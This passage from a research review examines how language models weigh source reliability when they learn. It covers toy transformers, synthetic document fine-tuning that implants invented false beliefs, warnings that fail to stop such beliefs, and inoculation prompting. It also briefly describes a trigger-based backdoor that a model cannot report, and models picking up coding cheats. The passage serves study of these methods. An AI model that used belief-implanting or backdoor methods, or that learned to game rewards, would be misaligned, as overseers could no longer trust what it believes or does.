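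These results don't clearly favour gradient alignment, even though all these networks are trained in small steps, because a small network can also learn a hidden variable. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to predict numbers from a linear rule. Some prompts included a description of the rule that was relevant with a fixed probability p. The description did not indicate p, so the network had to learn it from the training data.

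With no examples in the prompt, the ideal prediction is p times the one the description implies. Networks trained with p = 0.9 multiplied the implied prediction by about 0.88. They did the same when every description in the test was relevant, because nothing in the prompt indicated that the reliability had changed. So a network with no experience of language learned roughly how much to rely on a kind of statement, and stored this in its parameters.

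The experiment removes the main reason to think that a network trained from scratch is too simple for latent-source inference. But the network applied this weight to a description in its prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that reliability changes what the network stores during a training step. It also doesn't show that the network represents uncertainty about p, because a single fixed multiplier would produce the same predictions.

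No other group appears to have published a replication of the number or digit experiment. In the undated *Out-of-context learning interpretability*, Víctor Levoso Fernández proposed a related project for AI Safety Camp, a research programme. The project would find the simplest network that learns "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" in training and then infers "A leads to C", and work out how it does so. It does not seem to have led to a publication. Levoso Fernández thought toy models would probably not show this kind of behaviour at all. The number task is some evidence that they can, although its weak effect would make the mechanism hard to trace.

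Small networks would make some of the missing measurements much easier. A gradient for the number task takes up about 76 megabytes, excluding the token tables, so a GPU that holds only a few gradients for Pythia-2.8B could hold around a thousand of these. That is enough to compare definitions with questions about their own aliases and many others. The full-batch test would still take a lot of compute. The first stage of the number task has 83,200 texts, or about 163 batches per pass, so the same number of full-batch steps would process about 163 times as much text. An ordinary run takes three GPU-hours, so a full-batch run could take several hundred, and detecting such a weak effect would take many runs. The digit task would be a better place to start because its gap is larger, but it would first need a fixed dataset instead of an endless supply of new images.

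## Small models of each proposed mechanism

Nobody seems to have published a description of what happens inside a small network that shows implicit meta-learning. The closest research is on small models that do part of what one of the proposed mechanisms requires, such as detecting that a text is false or linking two facts that never appear together. The researchers were studying other questions, so we can't use their results to choose between gradient alignment and inference about the source, but the results do show whether each part can arise and under what kind of training.

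### True statements that appear together

Latent-source inference requires next-word prediction to produce an internal variable for truth or trust. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show how this can happen if true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events by whether they took place. Among pairs of events from the same article, 0.09% had both events labelled "certainly false", about twice the 0.044% expected if the labels were independent. This evidence is indirect because a "certainly false" event can appear in a true statement, such as a correct report that a strike did not go ahead.

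Their artificial texts have four tokens, x y x′ y′. The first pair is a subject and an attribute, such as "France" and "Paris", and the second pair is another subject and its attribute. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts can check the first pair and use the result to predict the second. If there are many possible attributes, knowing whether the text is true lowers the average loss on y′ by

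$$H(\rho) = -\rho \ln \rho - (1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho).$$

The reduction is 0.69 when half the texts are true, but only 0.056 at ρ = 0.99, the value in the main experiments.

A one-layer transformer trained on 512 subjects and 512 attributes learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 batches of 128 texts, it had memorised the facts and predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty, even after a false first pair. After about 7,500 batches, a linear classifier could suddenly distinguish true texts from false ones using the activations at x′. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised attribute after a false pair. This order makes sense because a model must learn the facts about France before it can recognise a false statement about it. Raising ρ to 0.999 only delayed the second phase, but the phase never occurred when every text was true.

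### How one layer checks a statement

Ravfogel and colleagues explain the mechanism in a simplified version of the network. Attention, the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier tokens, simply averages their contributions. Let $e_z$ stand for token z as an input, $u_z$ for token z as a prediction, and g(x) for the correct attribute of x. After training, the combined contribution of the first pair is roughly

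$$W(e_x + e_y) = -\alpha e_x + \alpha e_{g^{-1}(y)} + \beta u_{g(x)} - \beta u_y .$$

The four terms cancel if y is the correct attribute of x; otherwise, all four remain and make the vector longer. Layer normalisation then divides the whole vector by its length. With α = β = 1, the squared length at the attribute is 2 for a true pair and 3 for a false one, so a component that was 1 in both cases becomes 0.71 or 0.58. A single threshold can then separate true pairs from false ones. The rescaling also makes the next prediction more confident after a true pair.

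Normalisation is essential in this model. Before normalisation, each pair's vector is the sum of one vector per token, so the vectors for "France Paris" and "Japan Tokyo" add up to the same total as those for "France Tokyo" and "Japan Paris". A linear score therefore cannot be high for both true pairs and low for both false ones.

Two gradient steps on predicting the first attribute and one on predicting the second provably give the simplified network the structure in the formula, up to negligible terms. The steps use the expected loss over all possible texts, so the variance penalty from small batches doesn't contribute to the result. But the steps are very large, so the proof doesn't show that step size is irrelevant.

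With attention fixed in this way, the network learned to separate true from false pairs even when it had never seen a false one, so the ability can appear without the loss rewarding it. When Ravfogel and colleagues also let attention change, the network learned to ignore the first pair and the ability did not appear. A model could similarly lose its distinction between sources in the second stage of the tag experiment, where the loss doesn't reward it, though about 40 steps may be too few to undo what the model learned earlier.

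Larger models show parts of the same pattern. Transformers with two, five and nine layers, trained on simple English statements, also memorised first and separated true statements from false ones later. In Llama-3-8B, the correct final word of a statement was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Moving the activations towards the average for true statements raised the word's probability again.

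Pythia-6.9B, which belongs to the same family as the main model in the tag experiment, fits the toy mechanism less closely. Between training steps 3,000 and 143,000, the share of facts it could complete rose from 24% to 88%. Over the same period, a probe for whether the preceding sentences were true improved from 0.59 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two abilities improved together rather than in distinct phases, and layer normalisation did not seem to create the separation between true and false. The toy mechanism can therefore produce a truth variable, but Pythia probably uses a different mechanism.

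### From checking a text to learning from it

The truth variable in these experiments describes one short text, and the model computes it from facts it has already learned. A new definition of bgn can't be checked against such facts, so only the tag could indicate whether it is true. The experiments show that ordinary training can produce a hidden truth variable even when the reward is small and the text lacks the stylistic cues that the persona hypothesis assumes.

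The toy network also suggests how a truth variable could change learning. The gradient that Ravfogel and colleagues derive for their network is divided by the same length as the activations. Suppose the second subject is new. With α = β = 1 and the minor terms left out, the squared length at x′ is 2 after a true pair and about 2.44 after a false one. Under plain gradient descent, the first step on the new fact would then be about 10% smaller after a false pair, or about 42% smaller with α = β = 3. The difference would still affect the answer to a later question about the new subject alone.

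This would be an update-time effect in which the truth variable directly sets the size of the step. It follows from the formula, but the researchers did not test it. A simple test would involve training the network on known facts, continuing training on texts whose first pair is known and whose second subject is new, and then asking about the new subjects without context. A positive result would connect inference within a text to what the network stores in its parameters, which is the connection most needed to support latent-source inference.

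### Agents that agree with each other

Joshi and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on artificial texts, each of which names an agent and gives an equation. Each operator in the equations has one true and one false interpretation. For example, if the true interpretation of "op" is addition and the false one is subtraction, an agent who usually tells the truth would usually write that 3 op 2 is 5, while an agent who usually writes falsehoods would usually write 1. The agent's token works much like a source tag.

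The main test used seven agents and four operators. Agents A and B were usually truthful about all four operators, and C was usually untruthful about all of them. The other agents, D to G, appeared with only three operators and ranged from untruthful on all three (D) to truthful on all three (G). On the fourth operator, the model predicted true answers from G and false ones from D, with little variation between runs.

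In a second version, A, B and C were each truthful about only two operators, with little overlap. The model no longer extended the agents' behaviour consistently. It even predicted that G would be wrong about the fourth operator, although G had been truthful in every example the model had been given. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the training agent most similar to G, which agreed with G on two operators but was untruthful about the fourth.

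Their explanation doesn't require a notion of truth. If the model copies the agent most similar to G, G will appear truthful in the first version because A and B are truthful, and untruthful in the second because its closest match is untruthful. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can group sources by agreement, but weaker evidence that it groups them by truthfulness. The tag experiment requires less of a model, because a tag's record only has to carry over to more definitions of the same form.

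To see how the model chose an answer, the researchers trained linear probes to read both possible answers from its activations just before it replied:

| Agent | Probe for true answer | Control | Probe for false answer | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, untruthful | 93% | 48% | 96% | 25% |
| G, truthful | 100% | 46% | 79% | 24% |

The controls are probes for the answer to an unrelated operation. Both answers were available for both agents, so the model seems to compute both and then select one. This is a clear example of an answer-time effect, but the prompt names the source, as it did in the control version of the tag experiment. Arithmetic also makes it easy to have two answers ready because both follow from general rules, whereas a model can't work out a false name for bgn from a rule.

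Joshi and colleagues found a possible counterpart in a larger model. They fine-tuned Alpaca, an instruction-following model, on truthful answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Another model judged Alpaca's answers to unrelated test questions, and the share rated truthful rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%, while fine-tuning on two ordinary question-answering datasets gave 24% and 38%. This suggests that the model has a general setting for truthfulness, which fine-tuning can raise or lower. None of these experiments varied the batch size, so they provide no evidence about the bias of SGD.

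### Contradictory answers without a source

A model might also favour correct statements simply because they fit together better, even with no information about their source. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this by training transformers on 5,000 mathematical problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. In one version, the errors were random. In another, they followed a consistent false rule, such as always expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

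The usual measure asks whether the model gives a correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. Suppose that a model has no preference and gives half of its probability to correct solutions and half to wrong ones. If the wrong half is spread over 12 possible errors, each gets about 4%, so the correct solution wins every comparison. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of every error that the generator could have produced:

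$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)} .$$

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50% on this measure, however many errors are possible. The results for both versions were:

| Parameters | Random errors, pairwise wins | Random errors, corrected share | Consistent false rule, corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
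| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

With random errors, the model with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution, a weaker preference than the pairwise measure suggests. The figure was 59.4% for a model of the same size on a second dataset. The smallest models' low scores don't mean that they preferred errors, because small models also assign some probability to strings that never occurred. In a related calibration with no errors in the training data, the smallest model still scored only 64.1%.

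With the consistent false rule, models of all sizes showed no preference for the correct solution. The scores slightly below 50% arose because the false solutions were shorter on average, and at equal length the largest model scored 49.3%. With a different kind of consistent rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, the correct solution was still ahead with 55.6% at 86 million parameters, so consistency alone may not determine whether models prefer the correct solution.

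Krestnikov originally proposed compression as the cause, since a correct rule explains many answers at once, while a model has to memorise random errors individually. If so, more complicated false rules should lose more probability to the correct answer. Using two false rules instead of one, chosen at random for each problem, raised pairwise wins from 47% to 79% but left the corrected share at about 48%. A false rule with more stored constants did not raise the corrected share either. The revised paper withdraws the claim that the preference grows with the complexity of the errors.

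Predictability seems to matter more. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the share for correct solutions was about 55% to 57% when the errors were random. It fell to about 43% to 45% when a digit in the problem determined the error. Even then, the correct solution was more likely than the specific error in the data, with 65% of the probability at 474 million parameters. The two datasets contained different problems, so the lower share may reflect less confidence in the arithmetic rather than a shift towards the errors.

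These datasets have no source tags, so they don't test whether a model learns whom to trust. But "reliable" in the tag experiment could mean either true or useful. The unreliable definitions are false in an unpredictable way, since defining abc as Socrates gives no clue about whom the answers describe. A third tag could mark definitions that are wrong in a predictable way, such as always giving a birth date one century too early. A model should distrust this source if it tracks truth, but learn to correct the dates if it tracks usefulness. Gradient alignment could also favour these definitions, because a gradient step on a predictably wrong date can still improve the answer. The experiment would therefore distinguish trust from usefulness, but not inference about the source from gradient alignment.

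### Linking facts that never appear together

The gradient account is right only if training on one text can change a model's answers to questions that depend on another. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2025) proves when this happens in a simple setting. For some subjects, the training data includes both a fact, such as "lives in Paris", and its implication, "speaks French", in separate texts. For other subjects, it includes only the fact. The test is whether the model gives the matching implication for those subjects too.

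One study trained a one-layer attention model on 80 subjects in 20 groups of four. All members of a group shared a fact and an implication, but the model saw the implication for only one of them. In one version, the matrix that turns subjects into answers was the product of two trained matrices, the output and value matrices. The other version used a single merged matrix instead. The two versions can represent the same functions, and both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with two matrices gave the right implications for the other 60 subjects.

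The gradients make the difference easy to see. In the factorised version, each subject s has a vector $v_s$ and each answer a has a vector $o_a$, and the subject's contribution to the answer's score is $o_a \cdot v_s$. Suppose that Raul appears only with the fact that he lives in Paris. A step on this fact moves Raul's vector towards the vector for "Paris", which changes his score for "French" in proportion to

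$$o_{\text{Paris}} \cdot o_{\text{French}} .$$

In the factorised model, training on subjects who appeared with both "Paris" and "French" has already pulled the vectors for those answers together, so a gradient step that raises Raul's score for "Paris" also raises his score for "French". In the merged matrix, the two scores are separate parameters, so a step on one leaves the other unchanged. The gradients align in the factorised model because of how it stores its parameters.

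Huang and colleagues describe the same difference through the solutions that training approaches. Many matrices fit the training data. Gradient descent on the merged matrix tends towards the one with the smallest Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With two factors, it tends towards a small nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which favours matrices with few independent patterns. A small example shows why this matters. Let the columns stand for a subject with both answers and a subject with only the fact, and the rows for the fact and the implication:

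$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & t \end{pmatrix}$$

Training fixes three entries and leaves t, the missing implication, free.

| Missing entry t | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The Frobenius norm is smallest when the model gives the new subject no implication, and the nuclear norm is smallest when the new subject follows the pattern. In the full problem, the factorised solution gives the right implication a margin over the others of at least $\sqrt{m_{\text{train}}/m_{\text{test}}}$ or 1, whichever is smaller. Here $m_{\text{train}}$ is the number of subjects in each group with a training implication, and $m_{\text{test}}$ is the number without one. With one subject that has a training implication and three that don't, the margin is at least 0.58. In the merged solution, the margin is zero.

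This is an implicit bias, because it selects among solutions that fit the data equally well, but it is not the bias behind the strong claim about SGD. The proof assumes either gradient flow or a small enough step size, with every training text contributing to each step. The small-batch penalty of Smith and colleagues disappears under gradient flow, but the preference for a small nuclear norm remains. If full-batch training still produced a difference between the tags, part of that difference could therefore come from the bias of factorised matrices. Transformers normally have separate output and value matrices, so this bias may well be present in Pythia, although the proof covers only a very simple model with fixed attention.

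The bias does not explain why a source tag would matter. In the one-layer model, an answer's score is the sum of contributions from individual tokens. A tag would add the same amount to an answer's score for every alias, so it could change the update to an alias's vector only through the prediction error. To explain the tag's effect, the model would need a way for the tag to change how the alias is processed, such as the normalisation in Ravfogel and colleagues' network.

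The bias also applies to both meaningful and accidental associations. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five language models with seven to nine billion parameters on invented people, using either real pairs of cities and languages or arbitrary pairs, such as countries and programming languages. They then measured where each model ranked the correct implication among ten candidates, with 0 as the best rank. The models' average ranks ranged from 0 to 0.13 for real pairs and from 0.15 to 4.55 for arbitrary pairs. Five of the candidates were implications, so a model that had learned only the right type of answer would average about 2. Some models clearly learned the arbitrary pairs, while others did little better than that average or worse.

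### How little a fine-tuning update may need to change

The toy models have one to four layers, and it is not obvious that mechanisms this simple occur in a model with billions of parameters. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, offer some evidence that they can. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA on tasks that require drawing a general conclusion from many training examples. In one task, the model learned to make risky choices and then had to describe its own attitude to risk. In others, it had to identify a codenamed city from its distances to other places, or describe a function from its inputs and outputs.

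Changing a single layer was often enough. For risky choices, an adapter on layer 22 worked about as well as adapters on every layer. For functions and cities, an adapter on one well-chosen layer did much better than adapters on every layer, which almost completely failed the test. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger adapters overfitted the training examples.

The researchers compared what a single-layer adapter added to the model's activations at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the additions lay along one line, so the adapter had in effect become a steering vector, a fixed vector that shifts the model's activations in one direction. Steering vectors that the researchers trained directly, without an adapter, produced the same kind of generalisation. The researchers suggest that the base model already represents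 the relevant concept and that training only has to move the activations towards it.

The first stage of the tag experiment could work in a similar way, by attaching each tag to an existing direction for trustworthy or untrustworthy text. This would favour latent-source inference in large models, but it could not explain the second stage by itself, because one vector cannot store hundreds of links between aliases and people. At most, it could influence how the model stores them. To test this, researchers could take the change in activations that the first stage produces at the reliable tag, add it to a model trained only with a neutral tag, and then train that model on new definitions.

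The result might depend on how researchers choose the vector. For cities and functions, an obvious choice is the difference between the average activations for the real name and for the codename. The vectors that training found had little in common with this difference, and they also differed between training runs. A reliability direction computed by subtracting averages could therefore differ from the one the model uses, so a failed intervention would be weak evidence against inference.

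In a backdoor task, the model learned to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A constant vector was enough to produce this conditional behaviour on new examples of the training task. A vector can have different effects in different contexts because it can change what the model attends to. But the model could not report that it had a backdoor, whether the researchers used LoRA or a steering vector. A model could likewise treat two tags differently without representing reliability in a way it can use for other purposes.

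### The missing toy model

None of these studies combines source tags, separate texts and a second stage with new facts. A very small model could do so. It can reuse the earlier model, in which each alias has a two-component vector u and the prediction for a question is r · u, with r = (1, 0). Every definition states a value v of +1 or −1. The answers have the value w, which equals v for the reliable tag and −v for the unreliable one. Each tag has its own trainable direction d, and the prediction for a definition is d · u. The loss is half the squared error. Both tags start at d = (0, 1), and every u starts at zero.

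In the first stage, the questions give u a component of sign w along r. The definitions then move d by an amount proportional to

$$(v - d \cdot u)\, u ,$$

whose component along r has the sign of v · w. The reliable tag's direction turns towards r and the unreliable tag's turns away. If d changes a tenth as fast as u, its component along r ends at about 0.05 for the reliable tag and −0.05 for the unreliable one. Training on the new definitions alone would then move the answers slightly towards the stated value for reliable aliases and slightly away from it for unreliable ones. This happens with infinitely small steps on the full dataset, so in this model the ordinary loss is enough to produce implicit meta-learning.

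Small batches would push in the same direction. Early in training, the inner product of the gradients of a definition and its question with respect to u is close to v · w · (d · r), so increasing it also turns the reliable tag's direction towards r. An ordinary training run would mix the two causes. In a model this small, however, researchers could calculate the small-batch correction exactly and decide separately whether the correction and the ordinary loss may change d:

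| | Small-batch correction may change d | It may not |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss may change d | Both causes | Learning about the source only |
| Ordinary loss may not change d | Implicit bias of SGD only | No difference between tags |

Merging the factors, as Huang and colleagues did, would not be a useful third switch, because each combination would have its own parameter and a definition could not affect its question at all. The effect would then disappear under either account.

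A separate direction for each tag is the simplest kind of source variable. A fuller version would have many tags and derive their directions from a shared reliability score, which would also let researchers give a known source a new name. No published study appears to have built either version. The calculation above covers only the case in which the ordinary loss acts alone. It is still unknown how large a difference the small-batch correction could produce by itself at the step sizes used in practice.

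## Large models given credible sources and explicit warnings

Large language models learn from their pre-training text that some sources are better than others. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that when statements in a prompt conflict, models consistently favour the source with the better reputation, even when they can decline to answer. If inference about the source generally governs learning, the same preference should appear in training, so a model should learn more from a document that cites a famous university than from one that cites nobody, and very little from a document that is labelled as false. Two studies tested this with recent models, using ordinary prose instead of random tags. In both, these cues about reliability had surprisingly little effect.

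### Documents rewritten to look credible

*Believe It or Not* examines synthetic document fine-tuning, a way of giving a model a false belief. A language model writes thousands of varied documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, set in a world where a false claim is true. For each of 24 false claims, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Some claims were plausible recent news, while others contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

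To test the effect of credibility, they asked Claude to rewrite the finished documents with as few changes as possible:

| Change to the documents | Effect on belief |
|---|---|
| Well-known, credible people and institutions replace the fictional ones | No difference |
| Believable fictional people and institutions | No difference |
| No affiliations or other signs of credibility | No difference |
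| Everyday words replace technical language | Lower on some tests |

The paper shows the sizes only in a graph. The fall with everyday language was clearest on a test in which the model reads descriptions of the true and the false world and decides which is more likely. Those descriptions are highly technical, so a model trained on simpler text may just have been less familiar with their vocabulary. The rewriting also tended to make the documents more generic, so it is hard to tell whether technical language made them more trustworthy to the model or only more informative.

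The experiment is less damaging to latent-source inference than it looks. Implicit meta-learning is a difference between two sources within one model, whereas each of these models trained on documents of a single kind, and no other source contradicted them. The amount of text is also a problem. Suppose a reader thinks each document only slightly more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false, with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. Each document then raises the log odds of the claim by

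$$\ln\frac{0.51}{0.49} \approx 0.04 .$$

If the reader treats the documents as independent, 40,000 of them raise the log odds by 1,600, which amounts to certainty. A reader who trusted the documents far more would also be certain. In the same paper, belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, so a comparison near the lower end of that range would be a more sensitive test.

### Warnings that the claim is false

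The researchers also began every document with a disclaimer that someone had written it to make language models believe something false. One version labelled the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The disclaimers reduced the models' belief only in the most implausible claims. When asked directly, the models easily identified the documents as untrustworthy.

In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level Python textbook. They generated documents that present each claim as true, then added several sentences at the beginning and end of each document saying that the story is false and that nobody should believe it. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on each claim and asked it 50 questions about that claim,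 including some to test whether the model was doing more than repeating a phrase.

| What the model had trained on or read | Average belief in the claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the claims | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training on documents that also give the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Documents with warnings, read in the prompt | 15.3% |

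The warnings removed only about 4% of the increase in belief. Placing further warnings directly before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and a smaller Qwen model behaved the same way. *Research note on negated reward hacking* found in an informal test that a model still learned the coding cheats described in documents with warnings.

Mayne and colleagues also tried four other kinds of qualifier on the smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Some documents labelled the claim as fiction, for example, and others gave it a 3% probability of being true. Average belief rose from 12.0% to above 97% in every case, although a reader who accepted the stated probability would have ended at 3%.

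The model did learn the negation when it was part of the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". Belief was then 0% for one claim and 7% for another, about an invented man called Brennan Holloway who is not a dentist. When asked open-ended questions, the model answered that Holloway was not a dentist, but it sometimes filled in a blank with "dentist". Belief fell to 1.6% when the researchers excluded the words about dentistry from the loss, so most of the 7% was probably simple association.

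A denial within the sentence may act as a cue to the model, but it also changes the words that the model learns to produce. A document with a warning still trains the model to predict that Sheeran won, while a denial within the sentence trains it to predict "did not win". A model that ignored reliability would learn that difference too. The contrast is therefore weak evidence that models treat some warnings as information about a source and ignore others.

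Mayne and colleagues argue, with regard to implicit meta-learning, that if models have learned to tell true from false by modelling how different sources produce text, the mechanism either does not generalise broadly or is weaker than one might expect. The second possibility is plausible, because the effect of the random tags was small and a small effect would be hard to detect when belief is near 90%. The results rule out a strong filter on what the model learns, but a weak one could still operate at each training step and be hidden by the effect of training on many documents.

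It is also unclear how far the result extends to pre-training. Models treat Harry Potter as fictional even though the novels present their events as facts, probably because many other texts discuss the books and films as fiction. Those discussions would work more like a correction or denial within the sentence than like a warning at the top of a page. The fine-tuning also used LoRA, though results were similar at every adapter size tested. Dumas has released 24 adapters from a follow-on project that compares base and instruction-tuned models at several learning rates, but no results.

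### Understanding the cue in the prompt

The 15.3% figure shows that the model understood the warnings, since it mostly rejected the claims when the same documents were in its prompt. In the tag experiment, by contrast, the model favoured the reliable tag both when reading and in training. A cue that a model can use when reading a text will therefore not necessarily affect what it learns from training on that text.

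This argument works for plain denials but less well for stated degrees of reliability, which some models handle badly even in a prompt. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models a wrong answer from a source and varied how often the source was said to be correct. These are the rates at which the models went along with the wrong answer:

| Model | Source described as 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
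|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma responded strongly to the stated number, while Qwen hardly responded at all. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) compares such behaviour with Bayes' rule. The prompt described a predictor that picks the right one of four options with probability r and otherwise chooses at random among the wrong ones. Its advice should multiply the odds of the suggested option by

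$$\frac{3r}{1-r}.$$

At r = 25% the factor is 1, so the advice is worthless, and at r = 0 the suggested option cannot be right. Both models tested still moved towards the suggestion at both values. They also moved further towards it at 1% than at 5%, although the factor is 0.03 at 1% and 0.16 at 5%. A model that ignores a stated probability of 3% in training may therefore be failing to use the number at all. The result would be evidence against inference during training only if the same model properly discounted the claim when it appeared in the prompt.

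The gap between reading and training also appears with information other than warnings. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Models could generalise more flexibly from the prompt, though not in every case. Fine-tuning worked better when the data included conclusions that a model had drawn in context. For a document about Sheeran, that would mean adding the inference that he did not win, which is close to the within-sentence denial that worked in *Negation Neglect*.

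On an answer-time account, the model might store the claim with the warning, and should then discount the claim when asked about it. The fine-tuned models evidently did not do this. Retracted scientific papers may be a natural example. In rough early tests, members of Mayne's team saw models answer a relevant question with a retracted paper's findings, yet say the paper had been retracted when asked about the paper itself. They did not pursue this because the unretracted version may also have been in the training data. If the observation holds up, the models had stored the fact of the retraction but did not use it when giving the findings.

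### Two solutions with the same loss

Mayne and colleagues attribute their results to a bias in training towards representing claims as true. They tested this on the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. In the first phase, they trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on documents with repeated warnings and on 150 questions about the claim. The answers came from the original model and either denied the eruption or did not mention it. The model learned to predict the documents while continuing to deny the claim. Its loss on new documents of the same kind fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same value as after training without the questions.

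In the second phase, the researchers removed the questions and continued training on the documents. Belief in the eruption rose quickly. Among the claims they tested, belief rose most for the most plausible ones.

The model can therefore fit the documents without believing them, but with further training it comes to believe them. This is a problem for latent-source inference, because a model that had learned to treat the warnings as evidence would have no reason to start believing the documents after training on more warnings. It also strengthens the suspicion that the difference between the random tags would fade in a longer second stage, which would be easy to check.

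The experiment does not establish the strong claim about SGD, although that claim concerns this kind of preference between solutions with equal loss. The experiment did not vary the batch size, and other biases, such as the one from factorised matrices, do not need small batches. The losses were also equal only to two decimal places, so believing the claim in the training documents could still have lowered the loss slightly. Mayne and colleagues call their explanation partial because it does not cover where the bias comes from.

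Their design would nonetheless make a good test of the strong claim. Researchers could train several copies of the model from the end of the first phase, using different batch sizes but the same step size and number of steps. Because the copies would start with the same knowledge, this would avoid the main weakness of the earlier batch-size experiments, in which models trained with larger batches had also learned less. The return to belief should be slower with larger batches if the bias of SGD causes it, but batch size should matter little if the average gradient of the documents already points towards belief.

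### Contexts that do block learning

One cue in *Believe It or Not* did work. The researchers fine-tuned a model on chats whose system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation, described the false world and told the model to pretend it was real. Without that prompt, the model no longer showed the false belief. The researchers suggest that the gradient updates changed a part of the model that handles role-play and left its ordinary beliefs alone. A similar instruction at the top of documents prevented belief only in the most implausible claims, though it also lowered belief on the test with the two descriptions.

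A simpler explanation is that the system prompt had already stated the false claims, so the model had little left to learn from the answers that repeated them. *New News* (2025) calls this contextual shadowing. When Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct trained on questions and answers about a piece of news, putting the news earlier in the context prevented almost all the learning, and the same happened at every model size. Mayne and colleagues saw a similar effect in a short experiment that they left out of their paper. They added a paragraph describing the claim to the user's message and excluded that paragraph from the loss. The model acquired no belief in the claim, although every response it trained on contained an entire document.

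If the model gives probability p to the next word in the training text, the derivative of the loss with respect to that word's score is p − 1. If the model gives "Sheeran" a probability of 0.02 as the winner, the derivative has a magnitude of 0.98. If an earlier paragraph has named Sheeran and raised the probability to 0.95, the magnitude is 0.05, about a twentieth as large.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a more general version. Suppose that, before training, a model gives a response the probability p₀ in a neutral context and pₛ in the same context with an added instruction. The instruction accounts for

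$$A = \ln\frac{p_s}{p_0}$$

of the change that training would otherwise have to make. In the example, raising the probability from 0.02 to 0.99 requires a change of 3.90 in the log probability. The paragraph supplies 3.86 of this and leaves 0.04 for the parameters.

This also explains inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for an unwanted behaviour so that the model does not adopt it in general. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes a toy case in which all the training responses are in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompt says that the model always speaks Spanish, the model learns to use capitals but still answers in English once the prompt is removed. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), only prompts whose meaning fits the behaviour work, and they work by reducing the pressure on the model to change. A model's understanding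 of a cue can therefore control what it learns by changing what it predicts, without any judgement about trust.

A warning that a story is false does not make the model more likely to predict "Ed Sheeran", so the error stays large and the model learns the claim. *We should study the analogy between inoculation prompting* treats ignored warnings and imperfect inoculation as the same failure, in which a model trained to do something under a condition also does it without the condition. It then notes that inoculation usually works fairly well and warnings usually fail, which is odd if the two are alike. The reason may be that inoculation prompts make the training response predictable, while warnings do not.

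The longer disclaimers in *Believe It or Not* seem to contradict this, because they summarised the false story and still did not prevent belief. But they were part of the document, so the model may have learned the claim from the summary. Training on the same documents with and without the disclaimer in the loss would show whether it did.

Shadowing cannot explain the results with random tags, because it works by reducing the prediction error, and the model predicted definitions with both tags about equally well. A source tag would instead have to change a layer's input during training, and so change the direction of the update, as in the earlier example of an alias's vector.

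In Jang and colleagues' experiments, a model whose state was shifted during learning answered 94% of questions in a form it had not practised. Without the shift, but with 5% of the facts written in that form, the figure was 72%. A warning could have a comparable effect if it changed the model's state when the claim appears. Perhaps it does not do so during training, because the document is written as if its story were true and the warning does little to help predict the next word. The warning becomes relevant when the model answers a question with the document in its prompt, which would explain why the model uses the warning there but not in training. Researchers could test this by comparing the model's activations at the claim, with and without the warning, during training and in a prompt.

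On this view of the gradient account, a cue controls learning if it changes either the error or the input. This can explain the results, but it can also explain almost any other outcome unless someone measures the error and the input beforehand. It also doesn't depend on small batches, so it supports the weak claim but not the strong one. Framing can also matter in other ways. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares two sets of training data for the same false facts and finds that models believe them more deeply when the data describes a world where they are true than when it belongs to a set labelled "instructed-false".

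### Warnings with a track record

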